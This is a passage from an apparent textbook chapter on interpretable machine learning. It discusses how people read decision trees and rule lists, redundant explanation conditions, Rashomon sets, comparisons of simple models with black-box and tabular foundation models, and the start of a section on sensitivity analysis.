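The curves also revealed oddities in the records. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120, and no patient had a recorded value in that range. Whoever entered the data had coded both normal and unmeasured heart rates as 0, and 91% of patients had this value. A tree trained on these records might well split patients by whether their heart rate is below 10. Someone who didn't know about the coding would think the below-10 branch was for patients whose hearts had nearly stopped, when it mostly contained the healthier ones.

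### How well people read these models

The pneumonia researchers were experts reading a short rule. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, points out that calling a model simulatable doesn't tell us how much effort it takes to work out a prediction. A few experiments have measured that effort.

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) gave 51 business students the same kinds of classification problems in three formats: decision trees, rules, and decision tables, which are grids that list combinations of conditions next to their outcomes. The students answered most accurately, fastest and most confidently with the tables, and most said the tables were the easiest to use. Larger models made answers slower and less accurate in every format. So even if a tree and a table make the same predictions, people may understand one better than the other.

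Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible?*, asked 69 people 98 questions about trees that varied in their number of leaves, depth and branching. The best predictor of a question's difficulty was the depth of the deepest leaf a person had to find to answer it. This fits Lipton's observation that one can follow a single path through a tree too big to understand as a whole. The difficulty of a tree therefore also depends on what someone wants to know. An auditor checking whether the tree ever uses an address has to look at every path, whereas a clerk explaining one refusal needs only the path that led to it.

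In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied what makes a set of rules slow to read. They recruited people online and varied the number of rules, their length, and the number of intermediate concepts, which are terms defined in one line and used in another. Intermediate concepts slowed people down the most. Accuracy changed less than response time, perhaps because people could take as long as they needed. Participants also found it harder to say whether a change to the input would alter the prediction than to work out the prediction.

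These experiments mostly test whether people can answer questions about a model, but in the pneumonia project people needed to notice an error. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on this with 3,800 participants. Participants saw linear models' predictions of apartment prices, and some also saw the weights. People who saw a model with few features and visible weights were better at working out what it would predict. But people who could see the weights were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information. Linear models are not trees, and the participants were not property experts, so a doctor with a short rule list may do better. Still, the asthma error was easy to notice because the rule itself was absurd, whereas the apartment models had sensible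 weights and failed on unusual apartments.

### Conditions that a path does not need

Even when a reader correctly follows a case down to its leaf, some of the conditions on the path may be irrelevant to the prediction, so the obvious explanation, a list of all those conditions, may include more than it needs to.

In the loan tree, an applicant with an income of 42,000 and debts of 50,000 reaches a leaf marked "default" by the path "income above 30,000 and debts above 40,000". The income condition is unnecessary. Applicants with lower incomes get "default" when their debts exceed 5,000, so debts above 40,000 lead to "default" at any income. The path makes it look as if a good income had counted against the applicant. The income condition is also unnecessary in the path for applicants with low incomes and debts of at most 5,000, who would get "repay" with a high income too. Two of the tree's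 four paths therefore contain an unnecessary condition.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, use a still simpler function, "$x_1$ or $x_2$". A fire alarm computes this function if it goes off when at least one of two sensors detects smoke. A decision tree for this alarm checks the first sensor, and checks the second only if the first has detected nothing. When only the second sensor detects smoke, the path is "$x_1$ false, $x_2$ true", although $x_2$ alone is enough to set off the alarm. If the tree checks the second sensor first, the same problem occurs when only the first sensor detects smoke.

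The redundancy grows with the number of sensors. Whichever of the $n$ sensors the tree tests first, "yes" means "alarm" and "no" leaves the same problem with $n-1$ sensors. The tree is therefore a chain of $n$ tests, and the last path to "alarm" has $n$ conditions, of which $n-1$ are irrelevant. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that every tree that computes this function has such a path, however it is learned. Finding the smallest tree doesn't help, because the chain is already the smallest.

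Izza and colleagues measured how often paths contain unnecessary features by training trees on 67 public datasets with two programs. With Interpretable AI, a commercial tool that looks for optimal trees, they limited the depth to 6, and on average 32.1% of a tree's paths contained at least one unnecessary feature. With ITI, which prunes its trees but had no depth limit, the average was 46.9%. The redundancy could be much worse in deep trees. In a tree for a thyroid dataset, one path had 40 conditions, but the conditions on five or six features were enough to guarantee the prediction.

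Izza and colleagues also list 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers, each with at least one redundant path. Trees that have been proven optimal have redundant paths too. One that predicts rearrest has only five paths, and three of them contain an unnecessary feature.

A program can remove these conditions. It takes one feature on the path at a time, lets it have any value, and checks whether the case could now reach a leaf with a different prediction. If not, it permanently drops the feature. For the applicant with debts of 50,000, the program first lets income vary. Both leaves marked "repay" require debts of 40,000 or less, so the applicant still can't reach either of them, and the program drops income. It then lets debts vary, which makes a "repay" leaf reachable, so it keeps the condition on debts, leaving the explanation "debts above 40,000". In the experiments,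 this took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI and 0.29 seconds for ITI.

The resulting explanation has no condition that can still be dropped, but it may not be the shortest or the only one. For example, if three sensors detect smoke, any one of them explains the alarm. Izza and colleagues found a path with ten conditions that had 39 different explanations of this kind, each using two to four features. Finding the shortest explanation is NP-hard in general.

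Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees shouldn't count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. But a tree with redundant paths is still simulatable, because anyone can follow it to its prediction. The redundancy matters when people treat the path as a list of reasons. Izza and colleagues worry that it might distract a physician from the symptoms that matter, which is plausible, though they didn't test it on physicians. The redundant paths covered 20.1% of possible inputs for Interpretable AI and 37.7% for ITI. These figures count every combination of feature values equally, including combinations that hardly ever occur, so the share of actual cases affected may differ.

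Limiting a tree's depth does at least guarantee short explanations, since a path of four tests gives at most four conditions. But *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) shows that some functions have short explanations even though any tree for them must be deep. Suppose a committee of five decides by majority. Three votes on the winning side always explain the result. But if the first four votes checked are evenly split, the tree must also check the fifth, so it needs a depth of five. With 101 members, 51 votes are enough to explain the result, while the tree needs a depth of 101. A limit on depth therefore excludes some functions whose decisions all have explanations much shorter than the tree's depth.

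Cooper and colleagues also distinguish explaining a prediction from saying what would change it. If the hallway light had ten switches instead of two, flipping any one of them would still turn it on or off, so it is easy to say what would change the result. But to explain why the light is on, we have to give the positions of all ten switches, whichever model we use, because knowing only nine doesn't tell us whether the light is on.

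### Rules that depend on earlier rules

People can easily misread a late rule in a list if they forget the ones before it. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) reproduces a published rule list for stroke risk that ends with estimates of 4.6% for patients aged 70 or under and 8.7% for everyone else. The 4.6% applies only to patients who have none of the warning signs in the earlier rules. Someone who reads only the end of the list might apply it to a 65-year-old with hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body), but the first rule gives a risk of over 50% for patients over 60 with that condition.

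To state a late rule on its own, we have to add the negation of every earlier rule. If an earlier rule requires both $A$ and $B$, a case can miss it by failing either condition, so a rule that follows five such rules covers up to $2^5 = 32$ combinations of failed conditions. Explaining a single case is easier, because one failed condition is enough to show that an earlier rule doesn't apply. If the sixth rule also has two conditions, explaining a case that matches it takes at most seven conditions.

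We can often shorten this further, because it doesn't matter whether a case matches an earlier rule that makes the same prediction. In the rearrest list of Angelino and colleagues, all three rules predict "yes", so "more than 3 prior offences" fully explains a prediction made by the third rule. The default prediction of "no" applies only when a case matches none of the three rules. For a 45-year-old with three prior offences, "over 23 with no more than 3 prior offences" is enough to explain it, because nobody over 23 matches either of the first two rules.

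Izza and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that rule lists would have redundancy problems similar to those of trees. Cooper and colleagues note that the number of conditions needed to explain a list's prediction may grow with the number of features, even after all unnecessary conditions are removed. This doesn't happen with trees of a fixed depth.

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, tested whether people have trouble with the order of rules in a list. A decision set is a collection of rules that apply independently, so a person can read any one of them without the others. In a study with 47 students, those shown a decision set answered 97% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 82% for those shown a rule list. When they had to describe in their own words which cases belong to a class, the figures were 81% and 17%. The set and the list came from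 different learning programs, so order was not the only difference between them. But the large gap on the second task makes sense, because describing a class from a list means collecting all its rules and working out which earlier rules interfere with each. A drawback of decision sets is that two rules with different predictions may match the same case, and the model then needs a way to choose between them.

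Ordering also makes a list riskier to edit. If someone deletes a rule, the cases it captured move on to later rules, so that person has to check where they go. Without the rule about suspicious objects at the top of the New York weapons list, everyone stopped outdoors for that reason would get the prediction "no" instead of "yes".

### Many trees fit the same data

Reading a tree can also mislead people about the data. A slightly different dataset may produce a tree that starts with a different factor, so a tree that tests income first doesn't necessarily mean that income is the most important factor in whether people repay their loans.

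In the example with ten loans, the tree began with income, which had a weighted impurity of 0.317 against 0.40 for home ownership. Suppose the bank discovers a typing error, and one of the three low-income borrowers who defaulted actually had a high income. The high-income group now has 5 repaid loans and 2 defaults, and the low-income group has 1 repaid loan and 2 defaults. The weighted impurity for income becomes

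$$\frac{7}{10}\cdot 0.408 + \frac{3}{10}\cdot 0.444 = 0.419$$

Home ownership still has 0.40, so it becomes the first question. Every later question may change, because the program now chooses them for different groups of borrowers.

The problem also occurs with datasets larger than these ten loans. The statistician Leo Breiman, one of the inventors of CART, reported in 2001 that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error on test data. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability, but he warned that several models may be equally accurate and yet describe the data differently. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

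The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind that predict almost as well as the best one. For trees, Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, define it using the score $C(T)$, which is a tree's error rate plus a penalty for each leaf. If $T^*$ is the best tree up to some maximum depth and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, the set contains every tree $T$ up to that depth with

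$$C(T) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,C(T^*)$$

If the best tree scores 0.20 and the tolerance is 5%, every tree that scores 0.21 or less belongs to the set. Arslan and colleagues say that with only ten features and a depth of four, the set may contain more than $10^{12}$ trees. A person looking at one tree per second would need over 30,000 years to see them all.

It therefore helps to have the best trees first. TreeFARMS, the earlier program for this task, finds all the trees within a tolerance but doesn't produce them in order, so the user has to guess a tolerance that gives neither a handful of trees nor billions. Arslan and colleagues wrote SORTD, which produces them from best to worst. For a given first question, it keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side. Suppose the two best subtrees on the left add 0.10 and 0.40 to the score, and the two best on the right add 0.10 and 0.32. The best combination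 scores 0.20. The next best replaces one of its subtrees with the second best on that side, which gives 0.42 or 0.50. SORTD outputs the tree that scores 0.42 and keeps the other for later. It can stop after any number of trees and still have the best ones, and it was up to a hundred times faster than TreeFARMS.

An analyst can use these trees to check whether a conclusion holds beyond the one tree that the learning program happened to return. If every good tree uses prior offences but only half of them use age, a model can probably do without age. Address may still help predict the outcome even if one tree doesn't use it, since other good trees may. An analyst can also look for a tree that is simpler or fairer than the best one and almost as accurate. If the good trees give different decisions for an applicant, reading the path in one of them explains why that tree refused the applicant,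 but another, equally justifiable tree would have accepted the same person.

Counting trees can be misleading, because many of them may be different forms of the same model. The fire alarm with ten sensors has one smallest tree for each order of the sensors, so $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ trees agree on every input. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, explain that such duplicates can make up a significant share of a Rashomon set and distort estimates of feature importance. If one good model uses a single feature and has only one tree, while another is an "or" of three features and has six, an average over all seven trees gives the second model six times as much weight as the first.

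An earlier method for finding duplicate trees rewrote each tree as a shortest logical formula and compared the formulas. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that this can take exponential time and is unnecessary. Two trees differ only if some case can follow a path in one and a path with a different prediction in the other, so a program can compare each path in one tree with each path in the other.

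### Trees and rule bases too large to read

Large decision trees can be accurate but hard for people to understand, as early work on chess endgames showed. In the late 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie challenged Ross Quinlan to find a way to determine whether a position with king and rook against king and knight was lost for the knight's side within a fixed number of moves. Quinlan developed the tree-building algorithm ID3 in response. One version of the task covered 1.4 million positions, described by 49 yes-or-no features, and a correct tree needed about 150 nodes. The trees were accurate and fast, but chess experts couldn't make sense of them. In *Simplifying Decision Trees* (1987), Quinlan questioned whether such opaque structures counted as knowledge, however well they worked.

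Chess players understand an endgame through ideas such as a trapped knight or a pinned piece. The tree mixes 49 features in whatever order reduces entropy fastest, so the experts could follow a position to a leaf, in perhaps a dozen questions, but could not match the tree to any of those ideas.

Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie in Edinburgh, found a partial solution. For an endgame with king and rook against king and a pawn about to promote, he had an expert break the problem into smaller ones and then learned a small tree for each. The top tree tests the results of the trees below it. Each tree was small enough for the expert to read, but the expert had to supply the structure. Shapiro's positions later became a standard test dataset. Izza and colleagues trained an ordinary tree on them. The tree had 25 leaves and an accuracy of 96%, and 80% of its paths contained an unnecessary feature.

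Large rule bases had similar problems even when people wrote every rule. XCON was an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation used to check customers' orders for computers and work out how to assemble the parts. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported that it had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. It still worked, but its developers found it increasingly hard to modify. Unlike the rules in a list, each XCON rule could fire whenever its conditions held, and it then changed the partial configuration that other rules' conditions depended on. A developer could understand every word of a rule and still not know when it would fire or what else would happen as a result. The company began rewriting the system in a new language that made developers state more of this structure explicitly.

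### Predictive features and causes

Even a short, stable tree with no unnecessary conditions shows only which features the model uses to make predictions. The asthma rule was accurate, since asthmatics in the records died less often, but they did so because of the treatment they received. The rule was dangerous because the hospital would have used it to decide on treatment.

Caruana argues that whether such a pattern is an error depends on what people use the model for. An insurer estimating how much money to set aside for patients who survive needs to predict what will happen under the usual care, and a model that gives asthmatics a lower risk will do this better. A hospital choosing between admission and outpatient care needs to know what would happen without the usual care, so the same rule is harmful there. A reader can't tell from the rule alone which situation applies.

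Caruana says that removing the feature from the data doesn't solve the problem. The likely reason is that other features carry some of the same information. The pneumonia records include wheezing and chronic lung disease, so a model trained without the asthma column could still pick out many asthmatics and give them a low risk. The error would be spread over several features, where it's harder to see. Caruana recommends keeping the feature during training, so that the pattern is visible in that feature, and correcting the model afterwards.

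Additive models are the easiest to edit because each feature has a separate curve. In a tree, a question about asthma may have different questions below each answer, so someone who deletes it has to decide which of the two branches everyone should follow. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool for editing additive models and applies it to pneumonia risk. The model's predicted risk of death jumped by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87, which is hard to explain medically, so the person editing the model replaced the curve between 81 and 87 with a straight line. They also set the effect of asthma to zero, and called this a conservative choice because asthmatics arguably have a higher risk than other patients.

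The records can't show how much higher. To find out, researchers would need data on asthmatics with pneumonia who didn't receive early and intensive care, and Caruana and colleagues point out that it's usually unethical to change patients' treatment to collect such data.

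## When are small trees and rule lists as accurate as complex models?

The pneumonia researchers gave up some accuracy to get a model they could correct, and many researchers have considered this normal. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which combine many trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma.

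Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop falling rule lists and CORELS, disagrees. In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Her claim is about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, income and prior offences. If such data is well prepared, she writes, deep networks and large collections of trees often perform no better than logistic regression or rule lists. She reproduces a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that shows a smooth trade-off between the two, and points out that it isn't based on any data and its axes have no units.

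Rudin's view comes partly from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results, correcting problems in the data and training again, and its most accurate models used only a few meaningful features. Benchmarks can't measure these gains because their data is fixed. But a team could also use a readable model to clean up the data and then train a complex model on it, so these gains aren't necessarily a reason to choose a simple final model.

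### A three-rule list and a commercial score

COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is a trade secret, and it requires answers to more than 130 questions. Angelino and colleagues used records of 6,907 people in Broward County to compare COMPAS with rule lists from CORELS, including the three-rule list for predicting rearrest. They divided the records into ten parts and repeatedly trained on nine and tested on the tenth. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and they counted 5 or more as a prediction of rearrest.

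On average across the ten tests, the rule lists predicted correctly for 66.5% of people (standard deviation 1.8 percentage points) and COMPAS for 66.0% (1.9 points). Both were only about 12 points better than always predicting "no", which would be right about 54% of the time because 46% of these people faced a new charge. When Angelino and colleagues allowed CORELS to use only age and prior offences, it produced the same two-rule list from all ten training sets. This list predicts "yes" for people with more than three priors and for people under 25 with two or three, and it was also about as accurate as COMPAS.

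This comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than it may seem. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that its documentation suggests people could read the model if the company published it. The result therefore mainly shows that a secret formula and 130 questions did not improve accuracy. CORELS also had an advantage because it learned from the same county's records.

Angelino and colleagues ran a more direct test of complexity by training eight other algorithms on data about the same people. These included random forests and AdaBoost, which both combine many simple models. They found no statistically significant differences in accuracy, and accuracy varied far more between the ten tests than between algorithms. But the complex models were given only 13 yes-or-no features, such as whether someone was aged 18–20, which contained little detail. COMPAS used much more detailed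 information and was still no more accurate, which makes it less likely that the coarse features were hiding a large advantage for complex models.

The algorithms did differ on a set of New York police stops. Logistic regression, AdaBoost and support vector machines (another kind of classifier) found the largest share of the weapons but also raised the most false alarms. CORELS found a smaller share but raised relatively few false alarms. Which is better depends on how much weight you give a missed weapon compared with a needless search.

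### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

Whether someone faces a new charge within two years depends partly on things that no earlier record contains, such as whether they find a job. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that such randomness, or noise, makes it more likely that a simple model can match the accuracy of the best complex one.

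Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model has an error rate of $e$, and noise then flips each yes-or-no outcome with probability $\rho$. The model is now wrong whenever it was wrong before and the outcome didn't flip, or was right before and the outcome did flip:

$$e' = e(1-\rho) + (1-e)\rho = \rho + (1-2\rho)e$$

If $\rho$ is 0.2, the error of a complex model rises from 10% to 26% and that of a simple model from 15% to 29%, so the gap between them shrinks from five percentage points to three. An analyst willing to lose four points of accuracy for a readable model would now accept the simple one.

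Semenova and colleagues add an argument about how analysts choose models:

1. Noise makes a measured error rate less reliable. A single case counts as either 0 or 1 errors, with a variance of $e(1-e)$. For the complex model above, this variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19. On a sample of 100 cases, the standard deviation of its measured error rises from 3.0 to 4.4 points.
2. A program that searches through many complicated models is then more likely to pick one that fits the training data by luck and does worse on new data.
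3. An analyst who tests the model on held-back cases notices this and switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models are nearly as good as the best one in that class. Some of these good models may be simpler still.

The fourth step may be surprising, because a class of deeper trees usually contains more good models, but it also contains far more bad ones. Adding questions about useless features to a bad tree produces a huge number of other bad trees, and few additions make it good. Semenova and colleagues prove under certain assumptions that the fraction of good trees falls with depth, and observed the same pattern on real datasets for depths from 1 to 7.

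They also tested the effect of noise directly by flipping outcomes at random in four datasets and using cross-validation to choose the depth of CART trees. The best depth decreased as noise increased. In another experiment, they flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets and counted all the near-optimal trees of depth 4. On average, the number of these trees increased with noise.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. The link also doesn't guarantee a good simple model for any particular dataset. The argument in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) requires enough noise and simpler models that can approximate the complex ones well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) finds that most real tables seem to have many good models, but adds that exceptions are easy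 to construct. The light with ten switches is one such exception, because its outcomes have no noise and an accurate tree has to test every switch.

Whether a simple model can match a complex one also depends on the amount of data. In the bound that Semenova and colleagues use for their second step, the effect of the variance shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. A hospital with 500 records may gain nothing from a complex model, while one with five million similar records might be able to learn fine details despite the noise.

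### One tree and hundreds of trees

Some of the most accurate models for tabular data combine many trees, but nobody can read them the way one can read the loan tree. A random forest trains hundreds of trees on random samples of the data and averages their predictions or takes a vote. Gradient boosting trains trees one after another, each to correct the remaining errors. If someone earns 50,000 and the first tree predicts 42,000, the second might add 5,000 and the third 1,500, for a prediction of 48,500.

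A boosted model with 500 trees of depth 6 may have 32,000 leaves. To make one prediction by hand, a person would have to answer up to 3,000 questions and add up 500 numbers. Each question is as clear as those in the loan tree, but no single path explains the result because each leaf contributes only a small part of it. In a single tree of any size, one path determines the whole prediction. Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* that forests and boosted trees are formally weighted collections of if-then rules, and that people don't consider them interpretable because there are so many rules.

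When researchers report that "trees" beat neural networks on tabular data, they usually mean these ensembles. Such a result doesn't help a court that wants a model short enough to print on one page.

### Results on tables

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, with trees limited to a depth of 6. On the 137 datasets where the target is a number, single trees were in the lowest of three tiers. The best method was the explainable boosting machine, which, like Caruana's model of pneumonia risk, gives each feature its own curve. The second tier included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Trees did worse relative to the other methods when the test cases came from a different range of outcomes than the training cases.

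A likely reason is that a tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves, so it can make at most 64 different predictions. Suppose an apartment's price changes steadily with its floor area, the building's age and the distance from the city centre. If the tree splits equally on all three features, it can divide each into only four ranges, because $4^3 = 64$. A linear model can represent all three effects with three weights. The benchmark results fit this explanation, since trees did poorly where relationships were close to linear.

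On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the ranking mostly disappeared. The explainable boosting machine had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly, but the other methods' results overlapped. A coarse tree probably loses less accuracy here because it only has to put each case on the correct side of a boundary. GOSDT's optimal trees were much smaller than greedy ones and predicted almost as well, though they took about a hundred times as long to train. The benchmark doesn't include any black boxes, so it can't measure how much accuracy people lose by insisting on a readable model.

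For years, gradient boosting was the leading black-box method for data in tables. It consistently outperformed many neural networks in earlier comparisons, according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026). The newest competing methods are neural networks pretrained on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. A bank gives such a network its past loans and their outcomes together with a new application, and the network returns a prediction without further training. Baesens and colleagues tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults, and two of these pretrained networks, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results. Their advantage was largest when there were few cases or when defaults were rare.

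This is some evidence against the idea that all good methods perform equally well on tables, although the size of the advantage varies. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN had an average score of 0.854 on 49 classification datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost, a popular program for gradient boosting. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.010 to 0.047. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) gives mixed results for medical data:

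| Dataset | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 ± 0.022 | 0.842 ± 0.028 |
| Heart | 0.885 ± 0.041 | 0.901 ± 0.029 |
| MIMIC (intensive care) | 0.819 ± 0.005 | 0.792 ± 0.010 |
| eICU (intensive care) | 0.792 ± 0.002 | 0.759 ± 0.005 |

TabPFN-3's lead on the first two datasets is smaller than the variation in the scores, but XGBoost's lead on the intensive care data is clearer.

Papers from TabPFN's developers report larger advantages. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the strongest version leads every model outside its family by over 200 Elo points on TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 datasets. Elo ratings come from chess, where a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%. The ratings depend on how often a model wins, so a model could rate highly by winning on many datasets by tiny margins. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the next version leads TabPFN-3 by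 505 points on one leaderboard and 136 on another.

Boosted trees and networks are both black boxes, so these comparisons don't show how well a simpler model would do. Even if a network beats XGBoost, a short rule list may match both on a noisy outcome such as rearrest. The simplest way to find out is to train a black box and a rule list on the data in question. Rudin accepts this use of black boxes, since they can show how much accuracy is achievable. If a bank's best black box is no more accurate than its rule list, the bank has no reason to give up the rule list. If the black box is more accurate, the bank knows how much accuracy it would lose by using the rule list.

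### Images, sound and text

On images, single decision trees are much less accurate than neural networks. MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each with 28 × 28 pixels. A single decision tree that tests one pixel at a time needs hundreds of leaves to get roughly 88% of the test digits right (about 1,200 errors). Neural networks had reached 99.79% (21 errors) by 2013.

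The tree does worse because its questions test pixels at fixed positions. One question might be "is pixel 407 brighter than 0.4?", on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This pixel is near the centre of the image, so it's usually bright in a 1, which has a stroke down the middle, and dark in a 0, which has a hole there. If we move the 1 four pixels to the right, the stroke misses pixel 407 and the tree sends the image down the branch meant for zeros. Every pixel now has the value that was four places to its left, although a person still sees the same digit. A digit that can move up to four pixels in each direction has 81 possible positions, and a tree may need different questions for many of them. MNIST makes this easier for trees than most image datasets do, because its creators scaled the digits to a similar size and centred them.

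Greedy learning makes the problem worse. Suppose ten lamps stand in a circle and exactly two are lit. In pictures of class A, the lit lamps are next to each other, and in class B, one dark lamp separates them. Each class has ten pictures, one for each position around the circle. Each lamp is lit in two of the ten pictures in each class, so asking whether a given lamp is lit divides the pictures into two groups that are each half A and half B. As with the hallway light, a greedy program has no basis for choosing one question over another.

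A convolutional neural network, the kind long used for images, avoids this by applying the same small set of weights at every position. A unit that gives a weight of 1 to each of two neighbouring lamps and has a threshold of 1.5 is active only when both are lit. Copies of this unit around the circle detect a lit pair wherever it is, and another unit can check whether any copy is active. The network doesn't have to learn the pattern separately for each position.

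A reader also learns little from questions about single pixels. "Income above 30,000" describes an applicant, but pixel 407 is a place on a grid that may show part of a digit in one image and background in the next. Someone could follow a small tree of such questions by hand and still not learn what distinguishes a 7 from a 1. In Lipton's terms, the tree is simulatable but not decomposable.

Tables can have a milder form of this problem. Behzadimanesh and colleagues explain that rules about single features work well only if someone has supplied expressive features, and that otherwise the rules become longer and more numerous. Their example is predicting diabetes from a US health survey. A rule about body mass index, which is weight divided by height squared, needs only one threshold. With separate columns for weight and height, a tree needs a staircase of boxes, as it did for the ratio of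 debts to income. The success of small models therefore depends heavily on Rudin's condition that the features be meaningful. People have already created useful columns for many tables, but a photograph doesn't come with a column for whether it contains a wheel.

Sound has the same problem as images. A second of speech is often stored as a list of 16,000 numbers. If the recording starts a tenth of a second earlier, every sound moves 1,600 places later in the list, so a question about the 5,000th number is about a different part of the word.

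Text is a less extreme case because words do have meanings. A tree can check whether an email contains the word "refund", which may be enough to sort customer complaints. But in a film review, "good" might be part of "not good" or "good until the last half hour". "The bank sued the customer" and "the customer sued the bank" contain the same words, so a tree that checks only which words are present has to give them the same prediction. People can also ask for a refund by writing "reimburse me" or "I want my money back", and each new phrase may need another rule. A tree could take order into account by checking which word is in a particular position, but then adding one word at the beginning would shift all the others, as with pixels.

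The two sides of the debate are therefore largely talking about different data. Rudin's claim is about tables, and she grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. People who think accuracy requires a black box often have images or language in mind. Both can be right within one bank, where a rule list might do well on the columns of an application form while a network makes much better use of the applicant's letter. They still disagree about how much more accurate the best black boxes are on tables, and about whether networks for images have to be opaque. Rudin thinks designers can build some forms of interpretability into these networks without losing accuracy. In one later approach, a network recognises concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and a tree makes its decision from those concepts.

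## How does sensitivity analysis measure the influence of an input?

When a network is too complicated to read, an analyst can still run it on chosen inputs and record how the output changes. Engineers have long done this with computer simulations, such as flood models, whose equations are also hard to follow. Some methods change one input value once, while others run the model millions of times. These methods can disagree about which features matter, even on the same model.

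The following function is simple enough to check every method against:

$$f = x_1 + 3x_2x_3$$

The features are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. $x_2$ and $x_3$ interact, so raising $x_2$ raises the output when $x_3$ is positive, lowers it when $x_3$ is negative, and has no effect when $x_3$ is 0.

### One feature at a time

In the simplest procedure, the analyst picks a baseline case and changes one feature while holding the others fixed. At the baseline (0, 0, 0), moving $x_1$ from −1 to 1 moves the output from −1 to 1. Moving either $x_2$ or $x_3$ does nothing because the other is 0, so the analyst would conclude that only $x_1$ matters. But at the baseline (0, 1, 1), moving $x_2$ from −1 to 1 moves the output from −3 to 3, which is three times the effect of $x_1$.

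This procedure takes little computation because it needs only one run for the baseline and one for each new value. Ten features with five values each, including the baseline value, require 41 runs. But those values can be combined in almost ten million ways, and the 41 combinations the analyst tries all differ from the baseline in at most one feature. The analyst will therefore miss any interaction that appears only when two features both move away from the baseline.

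This limitation doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to know whether a different address would have changed one particular loan decision.

### Derivatives

The partial derivative of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature moves very slightly and the others stay fixed. For the example function, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2} = 3x_3, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_3} = 3x_2$$

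At the origin they are (1, 0, 0), so $x_2$ and $x_3$ again look irrelevant. At (0, 1, 1) they are (1, 3, 3).

In a neural network, the chain rule gives the derivatives exactly. The cheese festival unit from the first section computes a weighted sum $z$ and passes it through the sigmoid $\sigma$. Its derivative with respect to a feature is that feature's weight times the slope of the sigmoid, $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. With good weather alone, $z$ is 1 and the slope is about 0.197, so the derivative for a companion, whose weight is 2, is about 0.39. In a network with several layers, a program multiplies such weights and slopes from the output back to the input. One backward pass gives the derivatives for every feature of one case, and a saliency map applies this calculation to the pixels of an image. An analyst without access to the weights can estimate the derivatives by changing the features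 slightly, one at a time, which takes one extra run per feature.

A derivative may give a poor estimate of the effect of a larger change. A companion either comes or doesn't, and adding one raises $z$ from 1 to 3 and the output from 0.73 to 0.95. The output rises by 0.22 instead of the 0.39 estimated from the derivative, because the sigmoid flattens out. Derivatives are useless for models whose output changes in jumps. In the loan tree, the derivative with respect to income is 0 for every applicant whose income isn't exactly at a threshold.

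The derivative also depends on the input's units. If a bank records income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, the derivative becomes a thousand times smaller, although the model makes the same decisions. In *NeuralSens*, which describes a program for calculating such derivatives, Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020) therefore advise putting all features on a common scale first.

### Averaging derivatives over the data

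An analyst can avoid relying on one point by calculating the derivative for every case in a dataset. Two ways of summarising the results for feature $j$ over $N$ cases are the mean and the root mean square:

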